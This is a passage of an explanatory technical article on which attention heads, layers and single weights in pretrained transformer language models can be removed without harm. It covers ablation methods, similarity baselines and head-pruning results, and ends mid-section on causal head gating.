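# Redundant and Anomalous Structure in the Weights and Attention Heads of Pretrained Transformer Language Models

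## What are the parts of a transformer, and when is one redundant or anomalous?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. It consists of a stack of layers with the same layout, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can delete many components of a trained model, including whole attention heads and even whole layers, with little measured loss in performance, but in some models, setting a single weight to zero makes the output gibberish. Both findings matter to people who want to explain what a model computes and to people who want to shrink it by pruning (deleting weights) or quantization (storing each weight in fewer bits).

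### From token to prediction

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, gave a model the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", and the model assigned a probability of 81.4% to "cold". Most current models compute such probabilities in much the same steps. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out these steps for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

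A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, and an embedding table supplies a vector of $d$ numbers for each. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every later block adds its output. Each coordinate of the stream is a channel. A layer holds two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (the MLP, in many papers), which transforms each token's vector separately. If the rows of $H_i$ are the vectors of all tokens on entry to block $i$, and $F_i$ is what the block computes, then

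$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)).$$

In this "pre-norm" arrangement, the normalisation acts on the copy that enters the block and does not change the stream itself. A large value that one block adds therefore stays in the stream until a later block adds its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes another consequence of adding each block's output to the stream. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the layout gives no channel a special role. Many trained models nonetheless have extreme values that consistently appear in the same few channels.

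The normalisation divides a vector $h$ by the root mean square of its entries:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper form of the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. RMSNorm drops the subtraction and keeps the insensitivity to scale: doubling every entry of $h$ leaves the result unchanged. (Real models usually multiply each channel by a learned factor as well, but one can fold that factor into the next weight matrix.)

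An attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head has three matrices of size $d \times d_{\text{head}}$, which turn the normalised vector $\tilde h_j$ of every token into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_j = \tilde h_j W_Q,\qquad k_j = \tilde h_j W_K,\qquad v_j = \tilde h_j W_V.$$

For the token at position $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token up to and including $i$; a mask blocks the later ones. A softmax then exponentiates these scores and divides by their total:

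$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}.$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one over $j$. They set the mixture of values, and an output projection $W_O$ carries that mixture back to $d$ channels:

$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j\Big) W_O.$$

At the final "is" of the prompt, a head with most of its attention weight on "hot" would add a transformed version of the vector for "hot" to the residual stream.

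The four matrices of a head act only in pairs. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $\tilde h_i W_{QK}\tilde h_j^{\top}/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$ is the QK matrix. The head copies $\tilde h_j W_{OV}$ from token $j$, where $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$ is the OV matrix. So the QK matrix sets where the head attends and the OV matrix sets what it copies, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. Llama and its relatives rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. This rotation sits between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so a single QK matrix gives the exact score only for a token's attention to itself.

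Elhage and colleagues also show that the usual implementation, which concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large output matrix, is equivalent to adding up each head's output. Zeroing a head therefore removes one term from the sum. It also changes the input to every later block, whose outputs may change as a result.

The feed-forward block in most current models is the SwiGLU design, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced:

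$$F(\tilde h) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(\tilde h W_{\text{gate}})\odot \tilde h W_{\text{up}}\big)W_{\text{down}},\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each expand the vector, typically to three or four times its width, and the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ returns it to $d$ channels. The older design had two matrices and no entry-by-entry product. With the same number of parameters, SwiGLU lowered the average loss on a fill-in-the-gap task from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

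After the last layer, a final RMSNorm and a matrix turn the last token's vector into logits, one score for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) that the logits are a sum of contributions from the embedding, each head and each feed-forward block, because every block only adds to the stream. The final RMSNorm scales all these contributions by the same factor, which depends on their sum.

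### Where current models differ

The most common departure from ordinary multi-head attention is to share keys and values between query heads. To generate a token, a model must load the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, which limits its speed. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, reduced this loading with grouped-query attention, which divides the query heads into groups that each share one key head and one value head. This is the same as multi-head attention when each group contains one query head, and the same as the earlier multi-query design when one group contains them all. *HydraHead* (2026) describes grouped-query attention as the predominant choice in modern models. In the 1.61-billion-parameter model that *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents, 16 query heads share 4 key/value heads. Each query head has its own $W_Q$ but shares its $W_K$ with three others, so deleting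 one key/value head alters four query heads at once.

The Llama layout is a fair default. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 164 language-model architectures in the Hugging Face transformers library, a public collection of reference code, and found that 47 reuse core blocks of Llama's code. Shared code is an imperfect measure of architectural similarity, because it partly reflects the habits of the library's programmers and because changing two lines can greatly affect training. Qwen3 differs from Llama mainly by normalising queries and keys before the dot product. OLMo 2 does that too, and it normalises each block's output instead of its input, so it is not pre-norm.

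Hybrid models depart further from the standard transformer by combining full attention layers with other kinds of layer. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls them a mainstream choice and uses two, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, as baselines. For each layer of full attention, Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry a fixed-size memory forward instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Findings about softmax attention heads therefore apply to only a quarter of the layers in such a model. OLMo3 has three layers that attend only within a sliding window for each layer of full attention.

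### Three meanings of "redundant"

Whoever calls a deletion harmless needs a measure of harm, and the usual one is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, and lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten candidates at every step would have a perplexity of 10.

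In one sense, a component is redundant if removing it barely changes perplexity or some other score, so whether it counts as redundant can depend on the score. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, trained an on/off switch for each of the 1,200 heads of GPT-2-XL, an older model from OpenAI, to turn off as many heads as possible without raising perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They turned off 729, and perplexity on a separate part of WikiText fell from 10.08 to 9.16. Turning off 729 heads chosen at random gave an average perplexity of 146.82. The intact model could continue 5,590 passages of its training data word for word from a 16-token opening, but the pruned model could do this for only 315 of them. The 729 heads were therefore redundant for predicting Wikipedia text but not for reciting memorised text.

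A component may instead be redundant because another one does the same thing. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) looked for such duplicates in BERT, an early transformer. They grouped neurons (their word for single coordinates of a layer's output) whose activations rose and fell together, kept one at random from each group, and trained simple classifiers on what remained. They could drop 85% of the neurons with no loss of average accuracy. However, they dropped the neurons only from the classifiers' input, and BERT itself still ran in full. The result therefore shows that the dropped neurons carried little information of their own, but not whether BERT would work without them. Dalvi and colleagues also use "redundancy" for "a range of observations", including neurons that are merely irrelevant to a task.

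"Redundant" can also mean compressible, so that fewer numbers would do the same job. Every head is compressible in a trivial way. In the base model that Shazeer used, $d$ is 768 and $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64, so an OV matrix has 589,824 entries, but it is the product of two factors that have only 98,304 entries in total. For a less trivial case, Ainslie and colleagues took T5-XXL, a finished multi-head model, averaged the key and value matrices within each of eight groups of heads, and trained the result for a further 5% of the original steps. The average score over seven summarization, translation and question-answering datasets was 47.1, against 47.2 for the original, and inference took less than a fifth of the time. The keys and values could be compressed in this way but not deleted, because the heads would then have had nothing to attend to.

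A toy model shows how much these meanings can differ. It has two channels, one attention layer, no feed-forward block and a vocabulary of "cold" and "the", whose logits are the two channels after the final RMSNorm. The embedding of the last token is $(-1, 1)$, which favours "the", and two identical heads each add $(2, -2)$.

| Heads kept | Residual stream | After RMSNorm | Probability of "cold" | Perplexity if "cold" is correct |
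|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $(3, -3)$ | $(1, -1)$ | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| Either one | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, -1)$ | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| Neither | $(-1, 1)$ | $(-1, 1)$ | 0.12 | 8.39 |

Deleting either head alone does not change the model's output, because RMSNorm removes the resulting difference in length. Deleting both reverses the prediction. The pair is also compressible, since one head with a doubled $W_O$ would reproduce it exactly.

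If the embedding is changed to $(-3, 3)$ and the heads stay the same, the stream with both heads is $(1, -1)$ and the model still predicts "cold". With only one head, the stream is $(-1, 1)$ and the model predicts "the". The heads are still exact duplicates, but neither can be removed without changing the prediction. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the first case an OR gate, where any one of several inputs is enough to produce the effect, and the second an AND gate, where all of them must be present. (Their third type, the ADDER gate, covers inputs that each contribute a share.) A researcher who deletes one component at a time will score both heads of an OR gate as useless, though the model needs one of them.

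A component can also be removable without having a duplicate. If a head's output is close to zero on the test text, the head is removable on that text, even if no other head resembles it and its matrices cannot be compressed further.

### Two meanings of "anomalous"

A weight, channel or head can be anomalous because it is statistically unusual, as when one weight is forty times the size of its neighbours. Researchers can often see this without running any text through the model. It can also be anomalous because it is unusually important, meaning that altering it changes the output far more than altering others of its kind, which researchers can establish only by intervening on the model.

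A weight's size is a poor guide to its importance because its effect also depends on the activation it multiplies. Each weight in the down-projection multiplies one input activation and adds the product to one output channel. A weight of 5 with an activation of 0.01 contributes 0.05, while a weight of 0.5 with an activation of 200 contributes 100.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, make the comparison in real models. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-1B, they zeroed two weights that Yu and colleagues had located by tracing unusually large activations, and perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 13.09 to 47,951. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest down-projection weights instead, and perplexity barely changed. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 12.21, although its largest weights, at about 1.20, exceed OLMo-1B's, at 0.83.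 These results show that a large weight is not necessarily important, but the five models may still contain weights as critical as OLMo-1B's, since a search by size could easily miss them.

An outlying weight is not necessarily important to the model. The critical weight that Yu and colleagues found in Llama-7B is an outlier, and zeroing it alone raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.67 to 1,211. Zeroing 7,000 other outlying weights, some of them larger, raised it only to 6.08. The average loss per token rose by about 5.4 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. On the prompt about winter, removing the model's critical weights changed its top prediction from "cold" to "the", which had a probability of 9.0%.

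The head deletions were done in GPT-2-XL and the single-weight collapse was found in Llama-7B, but the layout these models share allows both effects in one model. The same model may lose many of its heads and still predict ordinary text as well as before, yet fail completely when one of its billions of weights is set to zero. An explanation has to account for both effects. It has to begin with the deletions, because a harmless deletion can mean that the component did nothing, that another component did the same job, or that the test didn't measure what was lost.

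## How do researchers look for such components, and how can a test mislead them?

The most direct way to learn whether a model needs a component is ablation. A researcher replaces the component's output with another value, runs the model and measures how much worse it predicts. The result depends on the replacement value, because later blocks always read some number from that place in the stream, and there is no number that represents an absent component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 paper on the reliability of circuits, points out that even zero is not guaranteed to be a neutral state for a component.

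### Overwriting a component's output

In zero ablation, the researcher sets a head's output to zero for every token. Mean ablation replaces the output on every input with the head's average output over a reference set of texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output from a run on another, randomly chosen text.

Suppose a head adds 10 to some channel on every token, give or take 0.1, and later blocks came to rely on this during training. Zero ablation would do great damage because it removes a constant the model needs. Mean and resample ablation would keep it and change almost nothing, because the head passes on hardly any information about the text.

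Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model's performance. It can delete information the model was using, or it can "spoof" later blocks by giving them false or contradictory information. Only the harm from deletion measures what the component contributed. In their test case, GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary hands an apple to someone, and the correct next word is "John". If a head carries the name and the researcher replaces its output with its output from a sentence about other people, the model loses "John" and also receives a wrong name.

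To reduce the second, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\,a),\,M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $M(x;a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and none of them beats $a^*$. They call this optimal ablation, and they also ran counterfactual ablation, which takes the component's value from the same sentence with different names.

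| Replacement | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median head or feed-forward block, zero ablation therefore overstated the damage about ninefold and mean ablation threefold. These figures come from one task in one small model. The best constant also depends on the task, so a component can score near zero on one task and still matter on another.

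Zero ablation is usually harsher than mean ablation in transformers, but not in every kind of network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, a 2024 paper on cutting out submodels, found that the submodel had to keep more components to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, a 2018 study of image classifiers, found that zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation in convolutional networks.

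Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain how the same operation can have such different effects. They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer, such as a true and a false statement of the same form. If a neuron has activation $a(x)$ on the prompt and $a(x')$ on its partner, setting it to $v$ amounts to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},\qquad m=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2},\qquad \Delta = a(x')-a(x).$$

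A dose of $+1$ leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and $-1$ gives the neuron the activation it has on the paired statement. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, setting the activation to 2 gives a dose of 0, but setting it to 0 gives a dose of $-2$. Zeroing this neuron therefore pushes its signal past "false" to a value that neither statement produces, rather than removing the signal.

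Researchers who ablate an attention head must also choose whether to let the change affect where later heads attend. To hold later heads' attention patterns fixed, they record every attention weight in a run of the intact model and reuse the weights in the ablated run. This isolates the effect on what later heads copy, while letting the patterns change is closer to what happens when someone deletes the head. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) tried both versions and found similar results.

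All these methods can miss the heads of an OR gate when they remove one component at a time, as Kadem and Zheng note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Later components may also compensate for the removed component.

Averages can also hide damage. *From Observation to Intervention*, a 2026 audit of the model OLMoE, removed feed-forward "experts", subnetworks from which the model selects a few for each token. At layer 15, removing the expert with the highest selection weight raised the average loss by 0.082 nats (units of natural-log loss), and removing the top three raised it by 0.214. After seven removals, a few of the 500 token positions accounted for nearly all the damage. The median rise was still below 0.02 nats, but the 95th percentile was 2.633.

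### Replacing or disturbing the weights

A researcher can alter a layer's weights, for instance by replacing them with another layer's weights or with the average of its neighbours' weights, or by adding random noise. These tests show how well the model tolerates a particular change, not how well it would do without the component. A layer with altered weights still adds its output to the residual stream, and that output may harm the model's performance more than removing the layer would.

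The effect of adding noise to a layer's weights depends on the size of the noise. If the noise has half the standard deviation of the weights, the noisy matrix still has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1.25}\approx 0.89$ with the original. If the model still performs well with this noise, its performance does not depend on the exact values of the weights, but it may still depend on the layer.

### Comparing activations and attention maps

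Researchers often look for duplicates by comparing what two components compute on the same text. A high similarity score is at best a reason to try an ablation, because the model can depend on small differences between the two outputs.

Attention maps are particularly easy to misread. Suppose one head gives three tokens the weights $(0.95, 0.05, 0)$ and another gives $(0.95, 0, 0.05)$. The two rows have a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Yet apart from the first token, the heads read from different tokens, and if the first token's value vector is close to zero, their outputs may have nothing in common. Heads with identical maps can also have different OV matrices. A large attention weight does not establish importance either. Kadem and Zheng review experiments in which very different attention patterns produced identical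 predictions.

Cosine similarity between residual-stream vectors can also mislead, because a few channels can dominate it. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to five channels often did so in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In XLNet's final layer, one of the 768 channels had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about $-0.08$ with a standard deviation of 0.77. That channel contributes about $180^2 = 32{,}400$ to the dot product of two unrelated tokens, while the squares of all the other channels in a vector add up to about 460. The cosine is therefore near 0.99 for almost any pair of tokens.

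Timkey and van Schijndel then set single channels to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The channels that dominated the similarity score did not dominate the predictions to the same degree. Subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation made cosine similarity agree better with human judgements of word similarity.

### Why a score needs a null baseline

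A similarity of 0.4 sounds like evidence of a relation, but one cannot tell without knowing what unrelated data would score. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure for comparing whole layers. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers on the same $n$ tokens, one token per row, with each column's mean subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

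where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Now fill both matrices with independent random numbers of variance 1, in $d$ columns each. $X^{\top}Y$ has $d^2$ entries, each a sum of $n$ random products, so its squared entries total about $d^2 n$. $X^{\top}X$ has $d$ diagonal entries near $n$ and about $d^2$ others with variance $n$, for a total of about $dn^2+d^2n$. The same holds for $Y^{\top}Y$. The ratio is

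$$\frac{d^2 n}{dn^2+d^2n}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,000 tokens, noise scores 0.43 in 768 channels and 0.80 in 4,096 channels. A researcher could conclude from this that larger models have more similar layers, even though the data are unrelated. Lowering the 4,096-channel baseline to 0.05 would take about 78,000 tokens.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) derives this dependence on width and proposes a general remedy. The method keeps $X$ fixed, shuffles the rows of $Y$ so that tokens no longer match, recomputes the score, and repeats the process many times. If the real score is higher than all of 199 shuffled scores, its $p$-value is $1/200$. The method assumes that rows are interchangeable, but neighbouring tokens in a text are not, so shuffling whole texts is safer.

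Searching for the best match raises the baseline further. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 30-layer models have 900, so the highest score will tend to be larger for the deeper pair even if all the scores are noise. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the search for every shuffle. Earlier work had found that networks' representations become more alike as the networks get larger. With this correction, that trend largely disappeared for CKA and similar global measures, though significant agreement remained about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours.

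The correction can also distort results. Real activations do not spread evenly over all channels, and *From Plato to Aristotle*, a 2026 analysis of these measures, shows that the CKA baseline grows with a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions that carry its variance. If the layers with the highest baseline determine a single threshold for a whole model pair, subtracting that threshold can reverse the ranking of model pairs. A debiased version of CKA avoids this problem because its baseline is zero for every pair of layers.

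Some tests need a baseline that shuffling cannot supply, such as a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 position paper, is named after a brain-imaging study whose standard analysis found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar experiment on a BERT with random weights. A simple classifier used the activations on 300 film-review sentences to predict whether a review was positive, and it reached nontrivial accuracy. It could do so because random layers still turn different words into different vectors. To judge whether a network has learned about sentiment, researchers therefore need to compare the classifier's accuracy with what it achieves on a random network, not just with chance.

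Ablations need a baseline that removes random components of the same kind. *Refit the Probe*, a 2026 study of Pythia and Mamba models, compares removing a chosen direction with removing random directions at the same layer. It concludes that ablation scores from the shallower half of either network can't be interpreted without this comparison. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro turned off 729 random heads in GPT-2-XL for the same purpose.

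### Statistics from weights, and a correlation of −0.5

Statistics computed from the weights alone take little compute and do not depend on a choice of test text. Because they use no text, they also cannot show which activations the weights will receive. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, measured how closely one neuron's output direction aligned with the input weights of later components, or readers, and scored this alignment against 2,000 random readers in the same layer. In four models, the score had rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 with the strength of the coupling found by intervention, but it did not indicate the coupling's sign. Singular values are instead compared with those of a random matrix of the same size.

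*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026) is an example of how a test can mislead without a baseline. The paper examines SmolLM2-135M, an open 30-layer model with 135 million parameters. Wietrzykowski subtracted each layer's weights from the next layer's, $\Delta_l = W_{l+1}-W_l$, and correlated successive differences. The average correlation was between $-0.497$ and $-0.505$ for all seven kinds of weight matrix. Wietrzykowski interpreted this as a "standing wave" in which each layer partially undoes the transformation before it.

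Layers with no relation to each other give the same number. Let $w_l$ be the weight at some fixed position in layer $l$, and suppose that these weights are independent across layers with the same variance $\sigma^2$. Two successive differences share only $w_{l+1}$, which enters one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_{l+1}-w_l,\;w_{l+2}-w_{l+1})=-\mathrm{Var}(w_{l+1})=-\sigma^2.$$

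Each difference has variance $2\sigma^2$, so

$$\rho(\Delta_l,\Delta_{l+1})=\frac{-\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{2\sigma^2}}=-\frac12.$$

Forecasters know this effect well. Nau warns in *Notes on nonseasonal ARIMA models* that differencing a series once too often produces strong negative correlation between successive values.

One can also work out what a real oscillation would look like. If weights in adjacent layers have correlation $r_1$ and weights two layers apart have correlation $r_2$, the formula becomes

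$$\rho=\frac{2r_1-1-r_2}{2(1-r_1)}.$$

Perfect alternation ($r_1=-1$, $r_2=1$) gives $-1$. The measurement provides no evidence of a wave, but it also does not prove that SmolLM2's layers are independent, because the result is $-0.5$ whenever $r_1=r_2$. The layers might all share a component, for instance, which the subtraction would cancel. Shuffling the layers would have exposed the problem, because the correlation would have stayed near $-0.5$.

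### Which of the SmolLM2 layer scores hold up

Wietrzykowski also scored each layer by replacing its weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights and measuring perplexity on ten sentences. The intact model's perplexity was 22.60, and replacing layer 17 lowered it by 0.6%. If the ten sentences contain 150 tokens, that is a total gain of 0.9 nats in log-probability. A single token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.5 would account for it, so small differences between layers on such a test mean little.

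Layers 0 and 29 both scored exactly 0.0, and the paper labels them redundant. But layer 0 has no layer before it and layer 29 has none after it, so the averaging formula is undefined for both. A score of exactly zero is to be expected if the program left them unchanged. When Wietrzykowski added noise to layer 29 with half the standard deviation of the layer's weights, perplexity rose to 1,289. Of the 13 layers he tested with noise, only layer 11 had a higher perplexity.

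This error also affects the joint test. When Wietrzykowski multiplied the weights of all nine "redundant" layers by zero, perplexity rose to 15.5 million. Layers 0 and 29 are among the nine and may have caused the collapse by themselves, so the test doesn't establish that layers that can be removed one at a time can't be removed together.

The paper's "anti-layers", 14 and 17, are supposed to make the model worse. But replacing layer 14 raised perplexity by 5.0%, so by this test the layer helps the model. The evidence that it is harmful comes from the noise test, which gave perplexities of 19.4 for layer 14 and 18.5 for layer 17, both below the baseline of 22.60. Layer 5 was also below the baseline, at 21.2, but is not labeled an anti-layer. The baseline is in doubt, because the percentages in the paper's table of joint manipulations imply an intact perplexity of 18.08. If that figure applies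 to the noise test too, noise raised perplexity by 7% in layer 14 and 2% in layer 17, and neither layer is harmful.

The result for layer 11 is much more reliable. Replacing the layer with its neighbours' average raised perplexity by 63,419%, to about 14,400. That is an increase of about 6.5 nats per token, too large to come from a few unlucky words. Noise in the same layer raised perplexity to 4,323, and after 200 steps of retraining that layer alone it was still 175.9. Both kinds of damage thus indicate that SmolLM2 is extremely sensitive to changes in layer 11, though neither identifies what the layer does. The scores for other layers depend more on the method. Replacing layer 10 raised perplexity about a hundredfold, but noise raised it only to 58.7.

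### A checklist for later claims

- Is there a null baseline? Random heads, random directions, shuffled layers or an untrained model should go through the same analysis, including any search for the best score.
- Did the researchers choose the components on one set of texts and score them on another, with enough tokens to show how the damage is spread?
- Do several types of ablation agree? If zero ablation does harm and mean ablation does not, the model may need only a constant.
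- Did they remove the components jointly as well as singly, and had the single test really measured each one?
- Did they test generation as well as multiple choice? A multiple-choice question requires only that the right answer outrank a few others, whereas in generation each mistake becomes part of the input. A model with a 99% chance of avoiding a serious error at each token has only a 13% chance of getting through 200 tokens without one.

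## How many attention heads can be removed?

Researchers have removed from about 6% to 92% of the attention heads they tested in trained transformers with little loss on their chosen measure. The range is wide partly because the experiments differed in whether they retrained the model while removing heads or left its weights unchanged, and in whether they removed one fixed set of heads or chose a new set for each input.

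### Two counts from 2019

The earliest counts come from encoder-decoder translation models, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. These models have encoder self-attention heads, decoder self-attention heads, and encoder-decoder heads, through which the decoder reads the source. The usual score is BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

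Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$ and trained the model to close as many gates as possible. The obvious penalty is the $L_0$ norm, which counts the open gates. But a count changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. They therefore drew each gate at random from a distribution between 0 and 1 that has some probability at exactly 0 and some at exactly 1. Training adjusts the distribution's parameters $\phi_i$, and the expected number of open gates is a smooth function of them:

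$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}}(\theta,\phi)+\lambda\sum_i\big(1-P(g_i=0\mid\phi_i)\big).$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. By the end of training, nearly every gate's probability of being open was close to 0 or 1, so the heads with closed gates could be removed and the rest run as an ordinary transformer.

"Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention: Specialized Heads Do the Heavy Lifting ..." reports removing heads from an English-Russian translation model with 48 encoder heads. On data from WMT, a translation benchmark, removing 38 of them lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. On film subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25. The heads that remained longest mostly had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. As more heads were removed, some that had tracked position began to track syntax as well.

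In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed the 96 encoder heads of an English-French translation model one at a time, without changing its weights. The model had 16 heads per layer. Only eight removals changed BLEU significantly, and four of those raised it. They also tried removing all but one head from a layer, using separate data to choose which head to keep. This made no significant difference in half of the translation model's attention layers, or in any layer of a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. However, it lowered BLEU by 18.9 points in the translation model's last encoder-decoder attention layer.

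To remove heads from the whole model at once, they needed an order. They gave each head a mask $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is gone, and defined the head's importance as

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|,$$

where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on input $x$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The derivative gives a straight-line estimate of how the loss would change if the mask went from 1 to 0. Without the absolute value, inputs on which the head helps would cancel inputs on which it hurts. A forward and a backward pass score all the heads together, which is much cheaper than one test run per head.

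Michel and colleagues rescaled the scores within each layer and removed the lowest-scoring heads first, 10% of the total at a time. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance noticeably suffered. Performance dropped sharply beyond that, and removing most heads together severely degraded it, even though most could be removed individually.

### Why the two counts differ

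Voita and colleagues removed 79% of the heads they tested, while Michel and colleagues removed about 20%. Retraining probably accounts for much of the gap. Voita and colleagues continued to train the encoder while they closed the gates on its heads, so the remaining heads and feed-forward blocks could adapt. They froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the encoder's work. Michel and colleagues also pruned each type of attention separately, which allows a rough comparison. With 20% of the encoder heads left and no retraining, BLEU fell from 36.05 to around 30. With 21% left and retraining, it fell by only 0.15. The loss was about forty times larger without retraining, although the models and test sets also differed.

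The two studies also counted different heads. All 38 heads in the larger count were encoder self-attention heads, and both groups found these easier to remove than encoder-decoder heads. When Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads of their model, they could remove 69 (48%) with no loss and 86 (60%) with a loss of about 0.24 BLEU.

The number of heads that can be removed also depends on how they are chosen. Gates that are trained together can adjust to each other, so one may stay open because another has closed. The importance score instead measures the effect of a small change to one mask in a model that still has all its heads. In the toy model where either of two identical heads is enough, both would score exactly zero, because a small change to either mask alters only the length of the residual stream, which RMSNorm cancels out. Recomputing the score after deleting one head would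 not help, because the remaining head would still score zero even though it is now necessary.

A head may contribute to the model's performance even if removing it alone has no statistically significant effect. Removing one encoder head lowered BLEU by 0.19, which was not statistically significant. If the effects simply added up, removing thirty such heads would lower BLEU by almost 6 points.

A model that can run with few heads may still have needed more of them to learn. Voita and colleagues trained new models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as their pruned models. The pruned models scored higher at every size. At the smallest size, 26 heads in total, the pruned model reached 28.90 BLEU and the new one 28.41. Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning at successive stages of training a smaller translation model. In the first two passes through the data, performance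 fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that the heads mattered about equally. By the tenth pass, some heads had become dispensable.

### Fixed sets of heads in decoder models

Many heads can sometimes be removed without retraining the weights. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro switched off 729 heads in GPT-2-XL, 61% of the total, and left its weights unchanged, but the removal was harmless only for predicting Wikipedia text.

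Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fitted gates to four frozen Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their gates can take any value between 0 and 1. If a head makes no difference to a task, its gate can end up anywhere, so an open gate does not by itself show that the head is useful. They dealt with this by fitting the gates twice from a shared starting point, each time with a small push in a known direction:

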